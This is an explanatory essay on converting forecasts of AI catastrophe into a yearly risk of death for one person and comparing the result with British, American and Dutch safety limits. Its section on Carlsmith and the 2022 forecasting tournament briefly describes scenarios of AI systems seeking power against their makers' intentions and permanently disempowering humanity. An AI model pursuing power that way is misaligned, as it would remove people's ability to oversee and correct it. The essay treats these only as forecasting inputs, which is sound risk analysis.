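# Converting AI catastrophe probabilities into a yearly risk of death for one person

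## What the conversion does and the terms it uses

People who estimate the danger from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually give one figure for a long period, such as a 10% chance of catastrophe this century. Safety regulators judge hazards by the chance that one person dies within a year. Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per year (the upper limit) as intolerable if somebody else imposes it on a member of the public. It treats a risk below 1 in a million per year (the lower limit) as broadly acceptable. Comparing an AI estimate with these limits requires converting it into a yearly risk of death for one person. The arithmetic is short, but the result can vary widely with the assumptions about time and about who dies.

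One reason to compare AI's risk with the HSE's limits is the debate over AI regulation. An increasingly popular way to decide when an AI system is too dangerous is to name capabilities it must not have. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe a more direct approach, which is to state how much risk would be too much. They consider such thresholds more principled than a list of capabilities. For example, a rule might forbid any system that raises the likelihood of a cybercrime of a given cost by more than a given number of percentage points. The HSE's limits are also risk thresholds, though they are set in terms of yearly risk of death instead of economic damage, and other industries have long worked under similar limits.

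### Why the two figures do not compare directly

The 10% probability covers a century and the limit of 1 in 10,000 covers a year, so the thousandfold ratio between them is meaningless. The statistician Salil Mehta (2016), in *Atrocious Math Mars Atlantic “Mass Extinction” Article*, used roulette to illustrate the mistake of comparing different periods. On any one spin, the ball is far less likely to land on green than on red, but green can look like the better bet if one counts several dozen spins for green and only the next spin for red. On a wheel with one green pocket, eighteen red and eighteen black, the ball is more likely to land on green at least once in twenty-five spins than on red in a single spin.

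"10% this century" is a *cumulative probability*, the chance that an event happens at least once before a stated date. The *time horizon* is the period from the day of the estimate to that date. The *annual risk* is the chance that the event happens within one year, given that it has not happened before. This condition matters for an event like extinction, which can happen only once.

Suppose both figures were yearly. They would still measure different things, since the AI estimate gives the chance of an event and the HSE's limits apply to *individual risk*, the chance per year that one person dies from a given hazard. Take a chemical plant with a 1 in 100 chance of exploding in any year, where an explosion would kill one in fifty of the people who live nearby. The annual risk of the event is 1 in 100. The individual risk for a neighbour is 1 in 5,000. Only the figure of 1 in 5,000 belongs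 beside the upper limit, and it is twice as high as the limit allows. (Regulators also look separately at *societal risk*, the chance per year of a single event that kills many people.)

Many AI figures are also conditional. A *conditional estimate* is a probability that assumes something else is true, for example that somebody builds human-level AI by 2070. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that such AI is built, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is, should put the chance of catastrophe by that route at 5%. Headlines tend to give the 10% without the condition, but regulatory limits apply to the risk that people actually run, so the 5% is the figure to convert.

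### A rough conversion

Take the 10% as unconditional, read "this century" as the next hundred years, and spread the risk evenly over them:

10% ÷ 100 years = 0.1% per year, or about 1 in 1,000 per year.

The exact formula gives a slightly higher rate, but the difference is too small to matter at this stage. If everyone dies in the event, 1 in 1,000 is also each person's yearly risk of death from it. That is ten times the upper limit and a thousand times the lower one.

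The phrase "10% this century" leaves several choices in this calculation open, including the start and end dates. From late 2026 to the end of 2100 is about 74 years, and 10% over 74 years is roughly 1 in 740 per year. If a forecaster meant only the years to 2050, the time horizon would be about 24 years, and the same 10% would be about 1 in 240 per year.

Spreading the risk evenly is a bigger assumption. It usually takes the form of the *constant-rate assumption*, under which the annual risk is the same in every year of the time horizon. This is reasonable for asteroid strikes, which are about as likely in one decade as in another, but much harder to defend for a technology that is still under development. If the whole 10% falls within a particular twenty years, perhaps because the first very capable systems appear then, the yearly risk is about 1 in 200 during those years, fifty times the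 upper limit, and zero before and after. Two forecasters who agree on the risk over the century can therefore disagree about whether it is intolerable this year.

One person's risk also depends on how many people the event kills. *Extinction* means the death of all humans, so one person's chance of dying from it equals the chance that it happens. But many AI estimates concern an *existential catastrophe*, which includes extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some people, conceivably most, may survive such a catastrophe but live under a regime or machines that they could never remove. If the event with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 kills one person in ten, the individual risk is 1 in 10,000 per year, exactly the upper limit. If there is also a 50% chance that the necessary AI never arrives, the risk falls to 1 in 20,000.

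The same "10%" can give a yearly risk anywhere from half the upper limit to fifty times it, without any very strange assumptions. All of the non-zero figures are well above the lower limit of 1 in a million; even 1 in 20,000 is fifty times that. Anyone who wanted to call the risk broadly acceptable would therefore have to dispute the 10% itself, or argue that the danger falls in other years, or that very few people would die.

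### Earlier comparisons

People were arguing about how small the chance of a global disaster must be to be acceptable before the current concern with AI. Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, examined the small upper bounds that two groups of physicists had put on the risk of a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical kind of matter that particle colliders might produce and that might destroy the Earth. In 2016, a comparison of extinction with everyday dangers reached a wide audience, but it contained an instructive error.

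*Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) estimated that, if the chance of human extinction were 0.1% each year, a typical person would be over five times as likely to die through extinction as on the road. The 0.1% came from the Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change. *The Atlantic* built an article around the claim, and other outlets followed. In *Fortune*, Geier's *Don’t Worry About Car Crashes* (2016) gave an American's chance of dying in a crash as 1 in 9,395 in a given year and 1 in 120 over a lifetime, and calculated that 0.1% a year adds up to a 9.5% chance of extinction over a century. That calculation reverses the rough conversion above and gives nearly the same result. Geier also gave 1 in 120 as 1.2%, when it is 0.8%.

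Mehta objected to the comparison on several grounds, some stronger than others. He pointed out that the average American then alive could expect about 43 more years, so nobody should compare a century of extinction risk with a lifetime of driving. This is a fair criticism of Geier's totals, but not of the yearly figures, 0.1% against about 0.01%, because a person's remaining lifespan does not affect their risk this year. Mehta also cut the near-term rate to a third, arguing that the risk of such a rare event must start low and climb over the century. Rarity alone does not justify this cut. An event with a constant chance of 1 in 1,000 per year is as likely next year as in year ninety, provided it has not happened by then. A rising risk needs some cause that grows, such as a technology that becomes more powerful.

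The multiplication was roughly right, but the worst problem was that nobody had estimated the 0.1% that went into it. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), a risk-communication specialist's reply to a journalist, describes how the error arose. The Stern Review had assumed a 0.1% annual chance of extinction in an economic model, to discuss how much weight future generations should get. The Global Priorities Project's 2016 report said Stern had "suggested" the figure, and a full-page quotation in the same report called it an "estimate". After a critic on Tumblr noticed, the Global Priorities Project acknowledged the mistake and *The Atlantic* corrected its article.

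Five years later Andrew Leigh, an Australian member of parliament and former professor of economics, made a similar comparison, this time with a number offered as an estimate. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord had put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6. Leigh compared this risk with road deaths in *What's the Worst That Could Happen?* (2021). According to the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia's summary of the book, a 1 in 6 chance makes a typical Australian fifteen times more likely to die in a species-ending catastrophe than in a car crash. The publisher's description of the 2024 paperback gives the same ratio for a typical resident of the United States.

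Only the American version works. A risk of 1 in 6 spread over a hundred years is about 1 in 600 per year, which is a little under sixteen times Geier's 1 in 9,395. Australia has less than half as many road deaths per head as the United States, so the ratio for an Australian should be over thirty.

Leigh's comparison covers more than AI, because Ord's 1 in 6 combines every hazard he considered, from asteroids to engineered pandemics. In *Meeting the challenge of Global Extinction* (2022), a review for the *Australian Book Review*, the former foreign minister Gareth Evans noted that Ord put out-of-control AI alone at 1 in 10, and nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. Evans called the individual figures "knowledgeable guesstimates". In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Leigh described the figures as "heavily back of the envelope numbers" for finding the right order of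 magnitude.

In the same interview, Leigh noted that 1 in 6 is about the chance that a 90-year-old will die within a year. This helps people imagine the size of the probability, but as a comparison of risks it has the same problem as the roulette comparison, because Ord's 1 in 6 covers a hundred years. The 90-year-old's yearly risk is roughly a hundred times higher.

Leigh's wording also switches between the two kinds of catastrophe. He told Carroll that existential risks would either end humanity or fundamentally alter its course, which is close to Ord's meaning. But in an article for the Lowy Institute, *What's the worst that could happen?*, he presented Ord's figure as the chance of a "species-ending event". He did so again in a later lecture as a government minister. According to AAP's *Fears rogue AI could lead to ultimate demise of humans*, he defined extinction as "No survivors, no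 recovery, no second act" and then cited the 1 in 6 as the odds of it. Some part of Ord's 1 in 6 covers futures in which people live on in a ruined or captive civilization, so the fifteen-to-one ratio with car crash deaths holds only if that part is negligible.

Other comparisons cover only AI. A 2022 calculation compared a young British man's chance of dying because of AI with his chance of dying from all other causes, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell has compared the odds of extinction from AI with the safety standards for nuclear power stations. The broadest collection of engineering limits in this debate is *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025), posted on the forum LessWrong on 9 September 2025, which covers buildings, bridges, cars, aircraft, rockets, reactors and carcinogens. It gives the limits as the base-10 logarithm of the odds, log₁₀(*p*/(1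 − *p*)). For small probabilities this amounts to counting zeros, so −4 is about 1 in 10,000 and −6 is about 1 in a million.

One entry contains the kind of conversion that AI estimates need. American bridge designers aim for a failure probability of about 1 in 4,300 over a 75-year service life (−3.63 as a base-10 logarithm). Zamalloa-Chion gives the yearly equivalent as about 1 in 320,000 (−5.51). AI forecasters have no equivalent of the fixed service life and long record of earlier bridges that engineers start with.

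Zamalloa-Chion concluded that many people worry too little about odds of extinction that lie "far in excess of the guidelines regulating individual human lives". The table supports this only loosely. It contains neither of the HSE's two limits, and Zamalloa-Chion did not convert any AI estimate into its units. Most of the entries limit the chance that a thing fails, such as a beam, a brake or a reactor core, rather than the chance that a person dies. Some limits apply per year, others per flight-hour, per launch or per lifetime. The American rules for commercial rockets show how much the choice of unit matters. They limit the risk from each launch to 1 in 10,000 for the public as a whole and to 1 in a million for the most exposed member of the public. A person who stood in the most exposed spot for a hundred launches a year could therefore run a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 without any operator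 breaking the rule.

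## Where the two regulatory limits come from and what they cover

Both limits grew out of a public planning inquiry in the 1980s into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, who chaired it, recommended in his 1986 report that the HSE publish guidelines on how much risk workers and the public should tolerate from nuclear power stations. He wanted the evaluation to be based on public opinion. The HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), a paper for general readers. It revised the paper in 1992, after a second inquiry, into a proposed station at Hinkley Point in Somerset, had examined it closely.

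Discussing "tolerable" risk in public was new. The HSE recalled that people had tended to let experts judge the size of industrial risks, and that some experts said openly that most of the public only wished to believe there was no risk. Other industries adopted the approach, and the HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended it to every hazard under the Health and Safety at Work Act, the main British safety law. Engineers usually quote the two limits from this later document.

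### The three regions and ALARP

In the HSE's sense, tolerating a risk means living with it for some benefit while somebody keeps it under review and reduces it where they can. Accepting a risk means taking it "pretty well as it is". The HSE uses this distinction to sort risks into three regions.

In the top region, which the HSE calls unacceptable, the regulator rules an activity out whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue it. In the middle region, people put up with a risk in return for benefits such as jobs, cheaper goods or electricity, on the understanding that it is assessed on the best available scientific evidence, kept as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and reviewed periodically. Risks in the bottom, "broadly acceptable" region resemble those that people regard as trivial in daily life. The HSE does not usually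 ask for more precautions there, but the law still requires any that are reasonably practicable.

ALARP is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because an operator may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a plant exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 50,000 yearly risk of death, and a new valve would halve that risk for thirty years. The valve would prevent 0.01 deaths a year, or 0.3 over its life. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the valve is worth £600,000. The operator would probably still have to fit the valve if it cost £1 million, but could refuse if it cost £50 million.

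The upper limit rests mainly on equity, the principle that everybody has a right to a certain level of protection however much other people gain. Below that limit, regulators mainly compare costs and benefits. The lowest result of the rough conversion above, 1 in 20,000 per year, is under the upper limit but would be tolerable only if nobody could reasonably reduce it further.

### Why 1 in 10,000

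The HSE first looked at death rates in British industry and found that about 1 in 1,000 per year was the most that any large group of workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as helicopter pilots, divers and demolition workers ran a higher risk. The HSE made 1 in 1,000 the limit for workers and reasoned that the limit for a member of the public should be at least ten times lower, which gave 1 in 10,000.

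The factor of ten is a judgement. To support it, the HSE pointed out that 1 in 10,000 was about the average yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident, and compared it with an average yearly chance of 1 in 300 of contracting fatal cancer. More than 5,000 people a year died on British roads when the HSE wrote, but the recent figure is about 1,600, which makes the average risk roughly 1 in 40,000. A limit set to match the average traffic risk would now be about four times stricter, but the HSE has kept its limit at 1 in 10,000.

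Michael Barnes, the barrister who ran the Hinkley Point inquiry, wanted to tighten the limit for the public to 1 in 100,000 per year. The HSE refused to impose this on every industrial plant, but adopted it as the benchmark for new nuclear power stations, where it considered the figure "broadly achievable and measurable". The HSE thus based its limits partly on what industry could achieve. In 2001 it added that it had derived its upper limits from the activities that are hardest to control, and that they reflected international agreements. The figure of 1 in 10,000 is therefore a ceiling for difficult cases and was never meant as a safety target for new technologies.

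In 1992 the limit covered the risk to any member of the public "from any single large scale hazardous plant". In 2001 the HSE dropped the reference to a single plant and applied the limit to people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". The 2001 wording excludes risks that people choose for themselves. For example, the HSE does not forbid five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend, although this carries a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 100, a hundred times the upper limit.

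The 2001 wording covers people who live beside a chemical works. It also covers most people who would be exposed to a danger from AI, since they have no say in how companies build it. But the wording is based on the assumption that society benefits from the activity, so it gives no allowance for a risk that benefits only the people who create it.

### Why 1 in a million

In 1992 the HSE justified the lower limit by comparing it with familiar dangers. One in a million per year was about the chance of dying by electrocution at home, and a hundredth of the chance of dying in traffic. People know about such risks and do not change their behaviour because of them, provided they get some benefit and somebody takes proper precautions.

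In 2001 the HSE compared the number with the risk of dying from any cause, which it put at about 1 in 100 per year averaged over a lifetime, since everyone dies once, after a life of somewhat less than a hundred years. A hazard at the lower limit increases that risk by one part in 10,000, and one at the upper limit increases it by one part in 100.

Averaging over a lifetime understates how much both additions raise the risk for young people. According to the HSE's 1992 figures, a British man of 20 had about a 1 in 1,100 chance of dying within the year, and a man of 60 had a 1 in 65 chance. An extra risk of 1 in 10,000 increases the younger man's risk by 11% and the older man's by well under 1%. At the lower limit, the increase is only about 0.1% even for the man of 20, so the case for calling 1 in a million tiny still holds.

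The HSE's second argument was that many activities with a risk near 1 in a million also reduce the background risk. Electricity kills people every year, but it also lights and heats homes and runs life-support machines, and the HSE judged that it saves many more lives than it takes. The argument depends on these benefits, because a hazard without them would add the same small amount to each person's risk without reducing any other risk.

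### The hypothetical person

Both limits apply to a *hypothetical person* in some fixed relation to the hazard, not to the average citizen or a real individual. Regulators may calculate the risk to the person most exposed to the hazard, or to someone who lives at a certain spot or follows an assumed pattern of life. For a chemical that harms people after long exposure, the hypothetical person might be a healthy worker who spends exactly forty hours a week on the job.

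Nuclear safety assessments use several such people. The HSE's examples are a child who never leaves the house nearest the site, a person who regularly eats the largest plausible amount of the local food that the plant contaminates most, and a person who stands at the worst spot throughout an accidental release. Assessors give these people the habits that would bring the highest realistic doses, so that the calculation does not understate the risk to anyone else.

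This method lets an inspector judge a plant before anyone lives near it, without assessing each neighbour separately. It also prevents employers from cheating by replacing workers every few months, which would keep each worker's exposure low without making the work any safer. The hypothetical worker's exposure would stay the same.

The choice of person matters much more for a chemical plant, where the risk falls quickly with distance, than for human extinction, which no one could escape by living elsewhere.

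### How the HSE uses the limits

The HSE describes the limits as "merely guidelines to be interpreted with commonsense". It also says that the upper limits "rarely bite", for two reasons. Hazards that expose individuals to such high risks usually alarm the public as well, and this alarm often influences the decision more than the calculated risk does. Most British industries also keep risks well below the limits.

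The death rates for 1999/2000 support this. The yearly risk was 1 in 12,984 in farming and forestry, 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying and 1 in 21,438 in construction. All three were less than a tenth of the limit for workers. In the service sector the risk was 1 in 388,565.

The HSE gives gas as an example of a risk to the public. Over the five years to 1998/99, fires, explosions and carbon monoxide from gas killed about 1 person in 1,510,000 per year, averaged over the population of Great Britain. This is below the lower limit, but the HSE still took enforcement action against landlords who were saving money by skipping simple safety checks. Their tenants, many of them young, faced a higher risk than the average.

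Public concern prompted a similar response after four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993. The death rate in adventure activities had been low, and British regulators normally reserve licensing for dangers such as explosives and nuclear plants. But a public consultation supported licensing commercial providers of certain adventure activities, and the scheme began in 1996.

The HSE can also place an activity in the top region when no calculation puts its risk above 1 in 10,000. It does this if the risk is so high, and so hard to control, that nobody could be confident in the available precautions, or if nothing can settle society's concerns about the activity. Such cases are rare. One is 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that vaporises readily, which makes exposure very difficult to control. Britain banned its manufacture and use in 1967, and the HSE explains the ban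 by these properties without giving a yearly risk. An argument that no known method could reliably control a very capable AI system would be a case of this kind, and would not require a conversion into yearly risk.

The HSE uses a stricter threshold than 1 in 10,000 when it advises councils on new houses near hazardous chemical plants. It advises against most housing where the hypothetical resident's risk of death would exceed 1 in 100,000 per year, raises no objection below 1 in a million, and looks more closely at cases in between. Refusing permission for new houses costs little compared with altering a plant that already has neighbours.

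### The limits in 2026

Both numbers are still in use, and the current dispute is about how the nuclear industry applies them. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear safety from the HSE, keeps them in its draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026). For deaths from radiation accidents, the draft sets an upper level of 1 in 10,000 per year, called the "basic safety level", and a lower level of 1 in a million per year, called the "regulatory focus level". The same levels apply to workers and the public. When the estimated risk is below the lower level, inspectors should check that the estimate is credible and then spend their time elsewhere.

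ONR says that this framework "has no legal status" and that nobody should treat the lower level as a target. An old plant may keep running above the upper level if its operator can show that no reasonable improvement is available in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk as soon as possible. Otherwise, ONR would consider shutting it down.

In its draft, ONR also asks assessors to compare the limits with realistic or best estimates of risk, because the original limits came from records of real industries. By this standard, a comparison with AI risk should use a forecaster's central estimate rather than a figure deliberately inflated for caution.

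The draft may still change. ONR consulted on it from 27 July to 18 September and expected to publish the final version in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future* (2026).

The revision follows complaints that nuclear regulation has become too cautious. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, an independent group commissioned by the prime minister, argued in its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that the government, rather than individual regulators, must define how much risk is tolerable. Ministers replied in the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) that they were not reviewing the HSE's framework, which they called a well-respected tool. They promised an expert panel on how the nuclear sector applies it, with a report due by June, and a legal definition of "grossly disproportionate" by the end of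 the year. The panel's work appears to be late. Wangmo (2026) wrote on 30 September, in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, that an assessment by the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found key clarifications, including those on risk definitions, to be over 90 days late.

The ministers' main example shows how a lower limit can become a target. They objected that nuclear guidance sets a radiation dose target for the public of 0.02 millisieverts a year, when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts from all sources. Radiation experts commonly assume a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert. On that assumption, the target dose carries a yearly risk of 1 in a million, the same as the lower limit, and the average dose carries a yearly risk of about 1 in 7,700, above the upper limit. The upper limit does not apply to the average dose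 because most of it comes from natural sources, but the comparison explains why ministers regard the target as excessive.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed in July to replace its requirement that radiation doses be "as low as reasonably achievable", the American counterpart of ALARP, with a "graded approach" to managing doses, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026).

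### American and Dutch limits

Unlike the British limits, which are fixed numbers, the NRC's goal for reactor accidents changes with the ordinary risks people face. In 1986 the commission decided that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the average nearby resident's risk of prompt death from other accidents. Americans then had a yearly risk of accidental death of about 5 in 10,000, so the goal works out at about 1 in 2 million per year. A second goal applies the same 0.1% to deaths from cancer.

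In the Netherlands, a hazardous installation may expose nearby households to a risk of death of at most 1 in a million per year. Dutch assessors calculate this risk for an imaginary person who stays at one spot all year without any protection. The HSE's lower limit is the same number, but it marks the point where a British regulator usually stops asking for improvements. For floods, which are harder to prevent, the Dutch standard is 1 in 100,000 per year.

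Whether an AI estimate exceeds the limit can depend on the regulator. The table compares four of these limits with two results from the rough conversion: 1 in 1,000 per year, from the simplest reading of "10% this century", and 1 in 20,000 per year, from the most lenient reading.

| Line | Yearly risk of death | A risk of 1 in 1,000 is | A risk of 1 in 20,000 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| British upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 10 times the line | half the line |
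| British benchmark for new nuclear stations (1992) | 1 in 100,000 | 100 times the line | 5 times the line |
| Dutch limit for homes near hazardous installations | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 times the line | 50 times the line |
| US goal for prompt deaths from reactor accidents | about 1 in 2,000,000 | 2,000 times the line | 100 times the line |

The higher estimate exceeds every threshold, and the lower one meets only the first, which is the loosest. The thresholds are not all equally binding, since the American figure is a goal and the Dutch one is a legal limit. The HSE set a stricter standard for new nuclear stations than for industry in general because designers can build safety in from the start. If the same reasoning holds for AI systems that nobody has built yet, 1 in 100,000 is arguably the better British comparison.

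### Mistakes in applying the limits

Even the industries for which the HSE wrote its guidance often misapply it. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, described the errors they had met as safety consultants to major-hazard plants. They found that two similar sites could work to targets that differed by orders of magnitude for no clear reason. Some sites may have spent heavily on protection they did not need while others had too little. In a few assessments, several errors had cancelled out, so the corrected answer was close to the original.

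Part of the trouble is that individual risk depends on how many people share a danger. Stanley and colleagues give the formula

individual risk = (*N* × *F*) ÷ *P*,

where *N* is the number of people an accident kills, *F* is its yearly frequency and *P* is the number of people who share the exposure. In one of their examples an accident kills six operators and four maintenance technicians. The operators look worse off, but the site employs 30 operators, who take turns on shift, and only eight technicians. If the accident has a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, each operator's risk is 1 in 50,000 and each technician's is 1 in 20,000.

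It is also difficult to decide which hazards to add together. Stanley and colleagues define individual risk as the total from every hazard a person meets, at work and at home. Nobody could apply the upper limit to this total, because traffic alone accounted for 1 in 10,000 when the HSE revised its guidance in 1992. The HSE's older wording avoids this problem by referring to a "single large scale hazardous plant". Engineers who assess one possible accident often make their target ten times stricter, because they assume the same site could have about ten accidents of similar size.

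The error that matters most for AI is adjusting the individual limit for the number of people who might die. Some companies reason that if a risk of 1 in 100,000 is tolerable for one person, the tolerable figure for ten people must be 1 in a million. Stanley and colleagues reject this, because the limit for an individual does not depend on how many other people might die. An accident that kills one person and an accident that kills a hundred can carry the same individual risk. The number of deaths affects only societal risk, for which the HSE has a separate criterion based on accidents that kill at least 50 people. At sites where one accident could kill many, the consultants consider societal risk the more appropriate measure and usually a much stricter one. Anyone who compares an AI estimate only with the two individual limits is therefore usually applying the less strict test.

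## The AI probability estimates that go into the conversion

AI forecasts are rarely as exact as the HSE's limits. Several of the best-known figures have no end date, and many cover outcomes that most people could survive.

Some of the figures are one person's judgement, such as those from Toby Ord in *The Precipice* and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Others come from panels that combine AI experts with *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. Rose Hadshar described the AI results of a large forecasting tournament in 2022, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives newer forecasts.

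Surveys reach more people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts. The newest study, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), gave a question from the larger survey to 241 language models instead of people.

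In the table, a dagger (†) marks an estimate with no end date, and a double dagger (‡) marks an estimate for an event that includes outcomes other than death. Converting either kind of estimate into a yearly risk of death requires an additional assumption.

| Who | Date | Event asked about, with the estimate | Time horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe: 10% ‡ | To 2120 | None |
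| Carlsmith | 2021, revised 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI: 5%, later over 10% ‡ | To 2070 | None |
| Superforecasters, Hadshar | 2022 | Extinction: median 0.38% | To 2100 | None |
| AI experts, Hadshar | 2022 | Extinction: median 3% | To 2100 | None |
| AI researchers, Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment: median 5%, mean 16.2% ‡ | None † | None |
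| AI researchers, Grace and colleagues | 2023 | The same: median 5%, mean 14.4% ‡ | 100 years | None |
| AI researchers, next survey in the series | December 2024 | The same: median 10%, mean 18% ‡ | None reported † | None reported |
| Experts, Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities: mean 21.5% ‡ | To late 2030 | No new AI-specific safeguards |
| AI experts, Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people: median 10% | To 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 |
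| AI experts, same panel | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people: median 5% | To 2100 | None |
| Evan Hubinger, researcher at the AI company Anthropic | September 2026 | Extinction: over 10% | Ten years | None |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly": 25% ‡ | None † | None |
| Language models, Kauk | November 2026 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment: median 10.0% ‡ | None † | None |

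The forecasts of an event that kills over 10% of people are unmarked, but they still overstate one person's risk of death, because most people might survive such an event.

### Ord and Carlsmith

Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for the century ending in 2120 is the oldest of these and probably the most quoted. He started from what he took to be the view of AI experts, that there is a roughly even chance of someone building AI within the century that outperforms people at almost every task. His total of 1 in 10 then implies about a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if such AI is built. Ord warned that the true figure could easily be three times higher or lower, a range of about 3% to 30%.

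Estimates for the same period vary widely. Hadshar lists Fodor's estimate of 0.0005% by 2120, which is 20,000 times lower than Ord's, although it covers only extinction.

Carlsmith broke the question into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. The systems he had in mind outperform people at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand their own situation. Hadshar gives his figures for the first four premises, all with a deadline of 2070:

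1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause great damage, say over $1 trillion in total (65%).

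Multiplied together, these come to about 13.5%. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists the remaining two premises: the power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers all of humanity, and this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's total was 5%, so he must have given these two a combined probability of about 37%. He made his report public in 2021 and raised the total to over 10% in May 2022.

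Carlsmith's estimate has a double dagger because people could survive this loss of power. He even considers that the AI systems might create a fairly good future, in which case the loss would matter less. His total covers only AI that seeks power against its makers' intentions, so it leaves out, for example, terrorists who use AI to design a virus.

The intermediate 13.5% is easy to misuse because the fourth premise concerns a trillion dollars of damage, which need not involve any deaths. Hadshar rounds the figure to 14% and places it beside forecasts of catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity.

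### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. They forecast alone and then in teams, argued with each other, revised their numbers and wrote out their reasons. The organisers gave prizes for good explanations as well as for accuracy.

The organisers could not check forecasts for 2050 or 2100 in time to award prizes, so for those dates they used *reciprocal scoring*. Each participant also predicted the answers of the other superforecasters and experts, and closer predictions scored better. This method rewards people for knowing what others think, and those people may or may not be better at estimating the risk.

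The tournament's definitions are much more precise than Ord's or Carlsmith's. A catastrophe had to kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant a population below 5,000. At most one person in about 1.6 million would survive that, so a conversion can treat extinction as certain death. The table gives the medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| Event caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
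|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Over 10% of people die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2030 at one in a million, and the experts put it two hundred times higher. For extinction by 2100, the experts' estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'.

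Both groups considered extinction several times less likely than a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Some participants argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI system would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. Others replied that AI might use up resources that humans need to survive, or might make the Earth uninhabitable while pursuing its own purposes, and that living in a remote place would not protect anyone in either case.

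The participants who did best at reciprocal scoring gave even lower figures. In the top fifth of each group, the median chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts, though the expert figure comes from only five people. Hadshar adds that superforecasters are a small community who often discuss forecasts, which may have helped them guess each other's answers. When the organisers later checked the questions that had resolved, they found almost no correlation between accuracy and views on long-term risk (Forecasting Research Institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*).

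After the tournament, 78 superforecasters and 23 experts also estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%.

A smaller project tried to find out why the two groups disagreed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the "concerned" participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the "skeptical" ones put it at 0.12%. The organisers chose the 22 participants because they disagreed, so these numbers should not stand for typical expert opinion.

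### The survey of AI researchers

In late 2023, Grace and colleagues sent a survey to researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, and about 15% replied. Many claims about what "AI researchers" believe come from this survey, and they differ depending on which of its questions is quoted.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three questions about extinction. The most general was about the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Its 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and Kauk reports that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The mean is over three times the median because a minority of participants gave very high numbers. Converting the mean instead of the median gives a correspondingly higher yearly risk.

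This question has no end date, so a respondent could have had the next twenty years in mind or the next thousand. A separate group of 655 researchers in the same survey answered the question with the words "within the next 100 years" added, and gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. The difference between the two groups' means is small enough to be chance, so most respondents to the undated question seem to have been thinking of roughly the next century. The dated version is better for calculating a yearly risk because it requires an assumption about deaths but not about the time horizon.

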